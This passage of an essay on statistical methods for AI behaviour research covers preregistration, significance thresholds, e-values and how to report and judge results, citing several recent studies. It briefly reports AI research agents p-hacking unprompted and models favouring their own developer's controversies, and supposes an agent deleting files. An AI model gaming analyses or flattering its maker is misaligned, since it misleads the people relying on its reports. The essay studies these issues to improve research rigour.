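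Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worthwhile for cheap experiments. They argue that it works for traditional experiments because high fixed costs already discourage endless searching. When an experiment costs a dollar, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because a commitment can discourage the searching that expense no longer prevents. She compares it to PROSPERO, a registry for systematic reviews, which has wide support even though reanalysing published studies is also nearly free.

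Her reply shows why researchers need some restraint, but preregistration may not provide it. A researcher can run the whole experiment in 30 seconds and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilot tests, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. The benefit is clearer for honest researchers, who can easily lose count of what they have tried. Vaccaro also cites evidence that preregistered studies of people report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting could explain this, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

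Cheap experiments have one safeguard: anyone can rerun them. If the best of fifteen useless prompts succeeded by luck, a fresh test of that prompt at 0.05 will find no significant effect 95% of the time. A rerun therefore exposes most chance results, as long as the model's answers vary between runs. It will not reveal that a prompt's effect is real but limited to one model.

### Registering for a model that nobody has yet

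Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a commitment that deals with both problems. It has four steps:

1. The researcher develops the prompts and the analysis on current models.
2. The researcher registers them, along with precise rules for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
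4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model.

Since the model is not available when the researcher registers the plan, no one outside its developer can have tried fifteen prompts on it.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In the first, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-generated or not. The reviews predate widely available language models, so they took the correct share to be zero. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The later day should have fewer about half the time. They counted a configuration (a combination of prompt and settings) as a successful "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

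Across 20 models and 11 configurations, Thomas and colleagues found 23 hacks on the reviews and 44 on the diaries. With the same configuration on the next model, 17 of the 23 (74%) and 32 of the 44 (73%) no longer worked. They also registered the experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, which came out six days later. Seven configurations had worked on the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

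These figures are more informative when compared with how often any configuration worked. On the diaries, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) crossed the threshold. Configurations that had crossed it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, so searching for them gave almost no advantage. On the reviews, the overall rate was 12%, and configurations that had worked on one model worked on the next 26% of the time, so some of the advantage carried over.

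A 27% rate of false findings is still much too high, mainly because the 53% bar is low. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose the bar to detect small shifts, and they note that a one-sided test at an alpha of 0.05 would require 59%. Only two of the 184 diary results reached that level, and neither configuration reached it on the next model. The protocol removes most of the benefit of searching, but it needs a proper significance threshold to control the remaining errors.

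Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only about 10 days for an eligible model. When Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the diary data, tests on the next model detected them about as often as repeat measurements on the same model. Waiting for a new model without committing in advance would not work as well, because four of the six models that came out after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration.

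The protocol suits claims about language models in general but is a poor test of a claim about one model. If a safety team finds that a deployed model deletes files under prompt B, the finding still matters even if the next model behaves well. Developers can also test their own models long before release, so a developer who uses the protocol should make only other companies' models eligible.

### Whether preregistration makes 0.005 unnecessary

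A critic of the 0.005 proposal could argue that preregistration solves the problem the lower threshold was meant to address. That depends on how much of the problem comes from unreported searches for significant results and how much comes from testing unlikely hypotheses.

In the earlier example, with prior odds of 1:10 and 80% power, there are ten true null hypotheses for every real effect. Running one registered test per hypothesis leaves the false positive shares unchanged. If researchers make fifteen undisclosed tries at each hypothesis at an alpha of 0.05, they can expect 5.4 false positives from the ten true null hypotheses and will almost certainly detect the real effect.

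| How researchers test each hypothesis | False positive share at 0.05 | False positive share at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen undisclosed tries | 84% | 42% |
| One registered test | 38% | 6% |

In this example, preregistration at 0.05 helps slightly more than a stricter threshold without preregistration. But 38% of significant findings are still false, because preregistering a hypothesis does not make it more likely to be true. A field that mostly tests unlikely hypotheses therefore needs both preregistration and a stricter threshold.

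The case for 0.005 is much weaker when the registered test follows up an earlier result, and Benjamin and colleagues set no threshold for replications. Suppose a pilot study's only test was significant at 0.05. With 80% power, that result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, and raises them from 1:10 to 1.6:1. A significant result at 0.05 in a registered test on fresh data, with the same power, multiplies them by 16 again. Only about 4% of the hypotheses that pass both tests are false.

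If the pilot result was the best of fifteen tries at the same hypothesis, it multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by only about 1.9, because 54% of true null hypotheses would also have passed. About 25% of the hypotheses that then pass a registered test at 0.05 are false, compared with 3% at 0.005. This is a good reason to require the history of pilot tests that Vaccaro asks for, since it lets readers judge how strict the registered test needs to be.

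### What to write down

For the two-prompt experiment, a plan could settle the main choices like this:

| Choice | A possible entry | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.005 | The team decides after seeing p = 0.017 whether that is good enough |
| Sidedness | Two-sided | A switch to a one-sided test halves the p-value to 0.008 |
| Independent unit | The scenario, averaging its 20 runs | Counting every run separately turns p = 0.36 into p = 0.017 |
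| Family | One primary test, of deleted files; four other behaviours are exploratory | The behaviour with the smallest p-value becomes the main result |
| Exclusions | Rerun an empty output once, then drop it and report how many there were | The team counts empty outputs as safe, unsafe or missing, whichever helps |
| Stopping rule | 100 scenarios under both prompts, with no test before the end | The team stops as soon as p falls below alpha |

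Whether a test is one-sided or two-sided matters most for results near the threshold. For *Corporate Loyalty*, a preregistered study of whether models go easy on the companies that made them, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own company's controversies than about others', with p-values below 0.00001 after correction. Switching between one-sided and two-sided tests could hardly change that conclusion, because doubling or halving such p-values leaves them far below 0.005.

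Finke and Casper used more judgement in choosing stories. They dropped three companies with little news coverage, set a relevance cut-off after looking at the distribution of scores, and added 15 stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba by hand because their search had found so few. Choices like these don't raise the false positive rate if researchers make them before seeing how the models respond, but adding or removing stories after seeing which ones produced a bias would.

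A plan also needs rules for handling problems. Thomas and colleagues, for example, specified that they would rerun each invalid answer once, exclude it if the rerun failed, and discard a model if more than half of its answers were invalid. Researchers can also register the conditions under which they will change a study partway through. Vaccaro gives the example of a team that will lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%.

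### What happens when researchers depart from the plan

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much two changes to an analysis plan can alter a p-value. The study measured how often six models leave out medical information that a user needs, giving each answer an omission score from 0 (nothing important missing) to 4 (no help at all). The first hypothesis was that every model's typical score is above 0.5. Gringras had registered a test on the average score for each scenario, excluding empty answers, but the analysis he ran counted each response separately and scored each empty answer as 4.

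All six models passed the test as he ran it, and the largest corrected p-value was 0.00003, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Under the registered analysis, five models passed and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). Eighteen of GPT-5.2's 125 scored responses were empty, and leaving them out lowers its average from 1.13 to 0.64. A stricter alpha such as 0.005 would not have changed GPT-5.2's result in his analysis, because 0.00003 is far below that threshold too.

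The change worked against another of Gringras's hypotheses, so it does not look like an attempt to get favourable results. He had predicted that models would withhold more from patients than from doctors. Scoring the empty answers as 4 made GPT-5.2 appear to withhold more from doctors, by 0.52 points. When those answers were excluded, as registered, it withheld more from patients, by 0.41 points. He also sets out the registered and actual analyses side by side, so readers can see the effect of each change.

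Two other departures are harder to assess. Gringras had planned to exclude pilot data, but 540 of the 785 main scores came from a pilot. He had also planned to compare the scoring model with physicians and revise its instructions if they agreed too little, but he did not run that check. For the seven responses where a comparison is possible, the model's average omission score was 1.43, and the two physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are very few, and the physicians used a different rubric, but the gap is much larger than the 0.5-point difference that decided the first hypothesis.

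*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* tested whether changes in a model's uncertainty as it reasons can predict whether its answer is right. The plan included Holm's correction, but the original analysis code omitted it. When the correction was applied later, the largest of the four p-values was 0.000009 and no conclusion changed.

A missing rule for ties had a bigger effect. One hypothesis was that a trained filter would accept fewer wrong answers than a simple rule when both accepted the same share of answers. Because many answers had tied scores, the first analysis let the filter accept far more answers than the rule did, 87% against 59% in one case, and the filter showed no clear advantage. After a correction made the shares equal, the filter passed the test on both registered datasets. The correction follows the plan more closely than the first analysis did, but it came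 after a disappointing result, so it matters that the paper reports both analyses.

The same study handled a smaller accident well. A crash left two different records for one problem, and the researchers made it a rule to keep the first before anyone calculated what difference that made, so the result could not influence the choice.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) takes a much stricter approach. It reports four preregistered studies of harnesses, which are the prompts, token limits and other software around a model. Xu and Chen froze each plan before running any model on the data reserved for replication and testing. In the fourth study, however, they did not commit certain hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed) before the first replication run, and they recorded this only after they knew the results. They therefore call every result of that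 study descriptive, although they still report the planned intervals.

Without the fingerprint, readers have less proof that the materials stayed the same, and downgrading the whole study kept the researchers from excusing the deviation for results they liked. The downgrade may still seem harsh, since a missing fingerprint does not bias a result. A milder rule would be enough for most departures. Researchers can report the registered analysis first and the changed one beside it, and treat a claim as exploratory if it succeeds only after the change.

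Some faults remain even when researchers follow their plan perfectly. Before the four studies, Xu and Chen found that software used in an earlier experiment had been sending models the correct answers along with the questions. The apparent improvement had replicated on new data because the replication used the same software.

### Testing before all the data are in

A team that can see its results as they arrive will be tempted to stop collecting data when they look good. Suppose the two prompts do not differ, and the team tests the data at five equally spaced points, stopping at the first significant result. Its false positive rate is about 14% at a stated alpha of 0.05 and about 1.7% at 0.005, both roughly three times the stated rate. If the team keeps collecting data and testing indefinitely, it will eventually reach significance at either threshold.

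Early tests are legitimate if the team plans for them. With five tests, it can keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by using a threshold of about 0.016 each time. Alternatively, it can require very strong evidence at the first test and gradually relax the threshold to about 0.041 at the final test. The second method reduces power only slightly and still lets the team stop early if prompt B is disastrous. With either method, the team must register the schedule.

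### E-values and an alpha chosen after the data

E-values let a team test as often as it likes without a schedule. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the winnings from a series of bets against the null hypothesis that start with a stake of $1. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the winnings have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A team that rejects the null hypothesis when its e-value reaches 1/alpha (20 for an alpha of 0.05, 200 for 0.005) therefore keeps its false positive rate at or below alpha, whenever it stops testing.

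The team could pair each run of prompt A with a run of prompt B and ignore pairs in which both runs are safe or both are unsafe. If the prompts have the same unsafe rate, the unsafe run in each remaining pair is equally likely to come from either prompt. If the true rates are 10% for prompt A and 15% for prompt B, the unsafe run comes from prompt B in about 61% of these pairs. The team starts with an e-value of 1 and multiplies it by 1.23 whenever the unsafe run comes from prompt B and by 0.77 whenever it comes from prompt A. When the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is (1.23 + 0.77) / 2 = 1, as required.

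If the rates really are 10% and 15%, the e-value reaches 20 after an average of about 550 runs per prompt and 200 after about 950. An ordinary one-sided test with 80% power needs about 540 runs per prompt at an alpha of 0.05 and 1,020 at 0.005. These numbers are similar, but the number of runs an e-value needs varies widely from one experiment to the next. The e-value method also depends on a good guess about the size of the effect. If prompt B adds only one or two percentage points, bets of this size are too large, and the e-value will usually shrink towards zero even though the null hypothesis is false.

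With a fixed amount of data, e-values are more demanding than p-values. In the original experiment, with 500 runs per prompt and p = 0.017, the data are at most about 17 times as probable under any particular difference as under the null hypothesis. An e-value based on that ratio would be below the 20 needed for significance even at 0.05.

In *Beyond Neyman–Pearson* (2024), the statistician Peter Grünwald shows that e-values also let researchers choose alpha after seeing the data. This is useful when the consequences of an error become clear only later, for example when a company decides to use prompt B in a medical product. If the chosen threshold is a, the team rejects only when its e-value is at least 1/a. If we record 1/a for every rejection and 0 otherwise, the recorded number is never larger than the e-value. Since an e-value averages at most 1 under a true null hypothesis, the recorded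 number does too, however the team chose a.

Ordinary p-values lack this property. Suppose a researcher always reports the strictest of four levels (0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001) that a result passes. When the null hypothesis is true, the average of the same recorded number is 3.1 instead of 1. If false positives at stricter levels do proportionally more harm, because people act on them with more confidence, this habit causes about three times the harm that the stated levels imply.

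Grünwald's guarantee is also weaker than the usual one because it limits the average harm over all the levels a researcher might choose, but does not ensure that claims made at 0.05 will be false positives in at most 5% of tests of true null hypotheses. Most of the case for preregistration remains. A developer and its critic could apply different alphas to the same e-value, but the team still has to choose the prompts, the outcome and the size of each bet before it sees the runs they apply to.

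### When an AI agent runs the analysis

Researchers increasingly have AI agents design experiments, run them and write up the results. Thomas and colleagues report that these agents often p-hack without being told to. They cite a 2025 paper by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah and a 2026 paper by Asher and colleagues on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, but they give no rates. An agent that runs 139 analyses overnight can produce a false discovery at the 0.005 threshold as easily as a person can, and the person who asked for the study may see only the last analysis.

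Automation also makes the problem easier to fix. If software outside the agent's control records every analysis, the team knows how many were tried and can correct for that number. Even correcting for 1,000 tests only about triples the number of runs needed. A team that pays for each run may spend less this way than by preventing the agent from exploring.

Researchers can also let the agent explore freely on one set of scenarios and release a second set only after it commits to a single analysis. This prevents the agent from fitting its analysis to the second set, but the agent could still choose a prompt that works on only one model. Thomas and colleagues therefore suggest building their protocol into automated research systems, so that an agent commits to its procedure and to the eligible models before the model for the final test comes out.

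## Reporting and judging a result

After running its planned analysis and obtaining p = 0.017, the team must decide how to report the result. Benjamin and colleagues would call it "suggestive", while Lakens and colleagues would judge it against the alpha the team justified beforehand. Other statisticians would report the p-value with everything else the team learned, without applying a significance threshold.

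### The case for no threshold

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, object that a result usually has to reach p < 0.05 before editors and researchers look closely at earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the design and data, the costs and benefits, or the novelty of the finding. McShane and colleagues would consider all of these together, with the p-value as one more piece of evidence on a continuous scale. They object to any statistical cut-off, including 0.005 and the conventional labels for Bayes factors, but they don't want to ban p-values.

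McShane and colleagues doubt that p-values are usually a good measure of evidence, even without a threshold. One reason is that the usual null hypothesis combines an effect of exactly zero with the assumption that nothing is wrong with the measurement or the statistical model. In the two-prompt experiment, a small p-value could mean that prompt B is worse, or that the scoring script makes more mistakes under prompt B.

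Labels can also lead researchers to report differences that the data don't support. Suppose the team repeats its experiment on another model and finds a rise from 10% to 13%, which gives p = 0.14. At an alpha of 0.05, the rise is significant for the original model but not for the other, so the team might report that prompt B is risky for only the original model. But the two rises differ by 2 percentage points, and a test of that difference gives p = 0.49.

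McShane and colleagues also object that, under the 0.005 proposal, the same evidence is judged differently depending on its order. If a study with p = 0.003 comes before one with p = 0.03, the later study counts as a successful replication. In the opposite order, the early result is only suggestive, and by the usual definition the two results conflict. The problem is real, but combining the studies easily avoids it. If they are equal in size, the combined p-value is about 0.0003 in either order.

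The campaign grew when Amrhein, Greenland and McShane gathered more than 800 signatures for their comment in *Nature*, *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (2019). They want authors to give exact p-values, such as 0.021, without stars or labels, and to discuss both ends of their confidence intervals. They don't want a threshold to determine which results authors interpret or journals publish. They would also rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals", according to EASE's *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019), a summary for science editors.

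### What a line fixed in advance does

Ioannidis (2019), in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*, expects researchers to abuse this freedom. At present, a researcher with p = 0.09 has to manipulate the analysis to get below 0.05 or describe the result as a "trend". Without a threshold, the researcher could claim an important finding and deny that any later replication had refuted it. Ioannidis adds that the campaign focuses on false claims of "no difference" but does little about false claims of a difference. He considers 0.05 a weak and easily abused filter, and wants researchers to choose a better one before each study, whether it uses p-values, Bayes factors or false discovery rates.

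In *P-value thresholds*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019) supports setting a minimum threshold for each test in advance but opposes using 0.05 out of habit, two practices that critics often attack together. She also wants researchers to report the exact p-value. In her view, a claim has not passed a genuine test if no result could have counted against it. Critics might answer that nobody would take a large p-value as evidence of an effect, but Mayo replies that this answer relies on a threshold.

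Her reply is only partly right. A reader can call p = 0.09 weak evidence without using a threshold, because by the bound given earlier the data are at most 1.7 times as probable if the effect exists as if it does not. For the same reason, *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) goes too far when it equates abandoning thresholds with abandoning p-values. But treating a p-value as a degree of evidence can't establish whether a prediction failed. If the team predicted that prompt B would be worse and got p = 0.09, it could call the result modest support. Readers can call it a failed test only if the team said beforehand what would count as success.

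Bayesian Spectacles' *Throwing out the Hypothesis-Testing Baby with the Statistically-Significant Bathwater* proposes a compromise that would retire statistical significance but keep hypothesis tests. The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s 2019 guidelines are another compromise. According to Mayo, they allow significance claims only for analyses whose plan controlled the false positive rate. For secondary outcomes without such a plan, authors report estimates and 95% intervals but no p-values. Studies of model behaviour could easily adopt this rule, because they often have one planned comparison and dozens of exploratory ones.

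### Which safety decisions are yes-or-no

Ioannidis points out that a regulator either licenses a drug or does not. AI developers face similar choices when they decide whether to release a model, stop a training run or give an agent access to the internet. Mindwise's *All we are saying is give p's a chance*, a blog post by a member of the team led by Lakens, rejects the no-threshold view because "sometimes you just have to make a decision." The post recommends a small alpha when the stakes are high. If the null hypothesis is "no hazard" and missing a hazard would be worse than a false alarm, that advice reverses and a larger alpha is better.

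Many questions in safety research are matters of degree and do not need a yes-or-no answer. Examples include how much a prompt raises the rate of unsafe actions, how two training methods compare, and how well the evidence supports a theory of deception. Some decisions that look binary have intermediate options. A company that is unsure about prompt B can use it for 1% of its customers and keep collecting data.

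McShane and colleagues accept that decisions sometimes need a threshold, but want to state it in terms of consequences. Their example is a firm that sends a costly offer only to customers from whom it expects a profit. In the written panel discussion by Benjamin and colleagues, McShane and Jennifer Tackett suggest that medical policy makers may not need to make hard decisions, because patients and their doctors can weigh the benefits and side effects. Leaving the decision to individual users would work less well for AI models, because the people harmed by an agent's mistakes often had no say in whether anyone used it.

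### The smallest effect of interest

Suppose prompt B saves a company $20,000 a month in staff time. The company runs 20,000 tasks a month, and each unsafe action costs $50 to repair. Each percentage point added to the unsafe rate means 200 more unsafe actions and $10,000 more in repairs, so the company should drop the prompt only if the rate rises by more than 2 points. Two points is its smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference that would change its decision, and an equivalence test would use that as the margin.

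With this number, the company can decide without a significance test. If it thinks that prompt B adds either nothing or 5 points, and puts the prior odds of a rise at 1:10, the probability of a rise given the data is about 64%. The expected cost is then $32,000 a month, and the company should drop the prompt even though p = 0.017 does not meet the 0.005 threshold. With prior odds of 1:30, the expected cost is about $18,000 a month, and the company should keep it.

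An effect can also pass any significance threshold and still be far too small to matter. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) studied whether open language models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. In one experiment, Moon showed 12 model versions their own answers to 50 questions, told them the probability that each answer was correct, and asked whether they would give the answer or abstain.

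When the stated probability is between 60% and 85%, a model that follows the rule answers if t is 0.5 and abstains if t is 0.9. When the probability is 20%, 40% or 95%, this change in t should make no difference. Moon measured how much raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the probability of answering in the first group of cases, and subtracted the drop in the second group. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored t would score 0.

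The average score was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.039 and p < 0.001. The estimate is nearly 30 standard errors above zero, so it would count as a discovery even under the five-sigma rule. But Moon had planned to treat a score of at least 0.30 as a clear sign that models apply the threshold, and an upper limit below 0.10 as a clear sign that they do not. The upper limit was 0.039, so by this standard the models clearly do not apply the threshold. The p-value is probably so small partly because Moon read the probability of each choice directly from the models instead of sampling their answers, which removes a major source of noise.

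The cut-offs involve some judgement. A model with the right thresholds that responded gradually instead of switching abruptly could score only 0.22, but 0.037 is still far below that. The models did better, averaging 0.182, when the prompt gave only the numbers, without the question and answer. They may therefore have more trouble applying the rule to their own answers than comparing two numbers.

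One instruction in the study had a large effect. With t at 0.75, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

### Three reports of the same experiment

The team could write up its two-prompt result in any of these ways:

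| Convention | Report |
|---|---|
| Alpha of 0.05 | Prompt B significantly increased unsafe actions (p = 0.017). |
| Alpha of 0.005 | The evidence that prompt B increases unsafe actions is suggestive, but does not reach our threshold of 0.005 (p = 0.017). |
| No threshold | The unsafe rate was 15% under prompt B and 10% under prompt A, a difference of 5 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 9.1, p = 0.017). |

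When a paper reports that a measure increased "significantly" at the 0.05 level, the result has passed a lenient test, but many readers will think the increase is large or certain. A report of significance at the 0.005 level gives a better idea of the strength of the evidence. Neither report gives the size of the increase, so readers can't tell whether it matters.

The report without a threshold gives the estimated size of the rise and its uncertainty. A reader whose smallest effect of interest is 2 points can see that the best estimate is above it, but that the data are also compatible with a rise too small to matter. However, this report doesn't commit the team to any criterion for judging the result. A developer could emphasise the lower end of the interval and a critic the upper end, and neither would have to say what result would have changed their mind.

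Reporting an interval also requires choosing an alpha, as *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) points out. A 95% interval corresponds to an alpha of 0.05, and a 99.5% interval, which here runs from −0.9 to 10.9, corresponds to an alpha of 0.005. Readers who check only whether an interval includes zero are performing a significance test.

The team can report the threshold, the estimate and the smallest rise that would matter together: "We planned to claim an increase only if p was 0.005 or lower. It was higher, so we do not claim one. The observed rise was 5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 9.1). We had set 2 points as the smallest rise that would matter, and we cannot tell from the data whether the true rise is larger than that."

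### Reporting a verdict at several alphas

Some researchers repeat their analysis at several alphas to show that the conclusion does not depend on one choice. For the two prompts this would add little, because p = 0.017 already means that the result is significant exactly when alpha is 0.017 or higher. The practice is more useful when alpha affects earlier steps of the analysis.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines the hypothesis that as neural networks become larger, their internal representations become more alike, even between image models and language models. Gröger and colleagues showed that common similarity scores also rise for unrelated networks when the networks are wider or have more layers to compare. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which image went with which text and recorded the scores that arose by chance.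 At an alpha of 0.05, they set the zero point at a score that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time, and rescaled everything above it. A different alpha would therefore change every score, and readers could not work out the new scores from a p-value.

They repeated the analysis at alphas of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. At all three levels, measures of overall similarity showed no trend towards convergence, while a measure of local similarity, which asks whether two networks place the same items close together, kept its upward trend. A stricter alpha lowered the scores slightly.

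Reporting only significance would have hidden this contrast. All 204 pairs of image and language models were significantly similar at 0.05, both overall and locally, and most had p-values of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can produce. But after the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard measure of overall similarity and only from 0.85 to 0.84 for the local one. Repeating the analysis at other alphas can't show whether the remaining correlation of 0.45 is small enough to ignore.

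A team that reports several alphas should still name beforehand the one that decides its main claim.

### Questions to ask of a finished study

The order of these questions matters, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. What result would have counted against the claim? If the researchers could have told much the same story whatever happened, they did not test it.

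2. Did they set out to prove danger or safety? Readers should distrust a claim of safety that rests on "no significant difference", especially if the interval includes a serious increase in harm.

3. When did they fix the threshold and the analysis, and can anyone else confirm it? An alpha that first appears beside a p-value just below it is a bad sign. Moon acknowledges that the abstention study's plan was self-attested. Its outside timestamp predates the grading, but the models had already produced the data behind the 0.037, so the timestamp can't prove that the cut-off of 0.10 came first. Any cut-off above 0.039 would have given the same verdict, which makes this less worrying.

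4. What counts as one observation? Something is wrong if the test uses thousands of observations but the claim is about scenarios or training methods, and the study has only a few of those. Moon's intervals reflect variation between questions, not between models, so they describe the 12 versions tested and not open models in general.

5. Would another way of scoring give the same verdict? Moon also tested whether models answer more readily when their stated confidence is above t. The effect was +0.062 when a language model graded the answers and −0.032 when a text-matching rule did. The language model is more trustworthy, since it agreed with audited labels on 97% of a random sample and the rule on 84%, but Moon still treats the finding as fragile.

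6. How many tests did the researchers run, and which did they correct together? Readers should be suspicious if the family first appears in the results section, or if the headline result was a minor outcome in the plan.

7. What changed after the plan? The warning sign is a claim that succeeds only under the changed analysis.

8. How does the interval compare with the smallest effect of interest? The warning signs are a p-value with no effect size, and a smallest effect that the researchers chose after seeing the interval.

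9. How little would it take to reverse the verdict? In one of Moon's comparisons, the 95% interval excluded zero, but regrading about 3 of the 500 replies from each model version would have erased the difference. A result this fragile needs more data before anyone relies on it.

10. Does the conclusion go further than the sample? A common sign is a title about "language models" above a study of one model in one scenario. The 12 versions in Moon's main analysis came from fairly small models. In a smaller exploratory test, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 on the measure where the others averaged 0.037, so a headline saying that language models can't apply a stated threshold would be wrong.
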